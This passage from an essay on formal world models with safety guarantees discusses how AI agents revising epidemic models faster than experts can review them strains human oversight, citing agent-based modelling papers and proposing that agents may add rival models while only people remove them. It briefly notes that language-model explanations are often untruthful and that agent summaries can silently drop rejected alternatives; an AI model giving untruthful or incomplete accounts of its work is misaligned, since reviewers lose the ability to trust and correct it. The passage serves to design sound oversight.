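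Examples can capture part of this knowledge. Dalrymple's plan included AI systems that would search for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. For example, an experienced engineer might see a simulated winter in which every broken line is back in service within a day. She might say that this never happens, even if she couldn't state a rule. The software could store that winter as a test and rerun it after every change, so her judgement would still affect the model after she left, at least for winters like that one.

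### Revision at the speed of AI

AI agents could also change a model faster than people can review it. If they propose 1,000 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them would occupy about 21 people full time. Approvals also go out of date. Suppose an expert's approval of one module depends on that module and five others, and agents change each of the six once a week. Her approval would last little more than a day on average.

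People already cut back on review when they are in a hurry. During the Zika epidemic, a team of experts built a structured map of what researchers did and did not know about the virus. *Informing epidemic (research) responses in a timely fashion by knowledge management* explains that the team did not use formal procedures for reaching expert consensus because these were too slow for an emerging epidemic, but it still recorded evidence for everything it included. *Conceptual Modeling of mRNA Decay Provokes New Hypotheses* turned 43 papers about how cells break down genetic messages into one consistent formal model, which it called "a huge undertaking in itself". To handle thousands of papers, it proposed that software extract each fact and check it formally, with experts confirming it only "if needed".

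Researchers have since begun to hand such work to AI agents. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) gave agents epidemic-modelling tasks with either a modelling library and its documentation alone, or those plus a framework for agents. In both conditions, the instructions required a short summary of the agent's results at the end, but not a list of the alternatives it had rejected. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that goes from a question to a finished paper. One agent passes its findings to the others on a form with fields for the disease, the goal and a suitable type of model with its parameters. If the literature supports two rival models, such a form makes it easy to lose one of them at the start.

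AI reviewers could reduce the backlog, but Dalrymple warned that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the formal model, because such explanations are often untruthful.

Designers could instead freeze the version that a proof relies on and let agents keep working on other branches. This gives reviewers time, but an epidemic may change while they read. It would help to let agents add a rival model to the set at any time but allow only people to remove one. The change from 0.3 to 0.2 would then immediately add 0.2 as a second possibility, and the guarantee would have to hold for both numbers until the experts had seen the blood survey. An unreviewed addition can't weaken the guarantee, because a plan that is safe under every model in the larger set is also safe under every model in the original set. But it can make the guarantee impossible to prove, so agents that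 add models freely would create a different backlog, of models that someone competent has to rule out.
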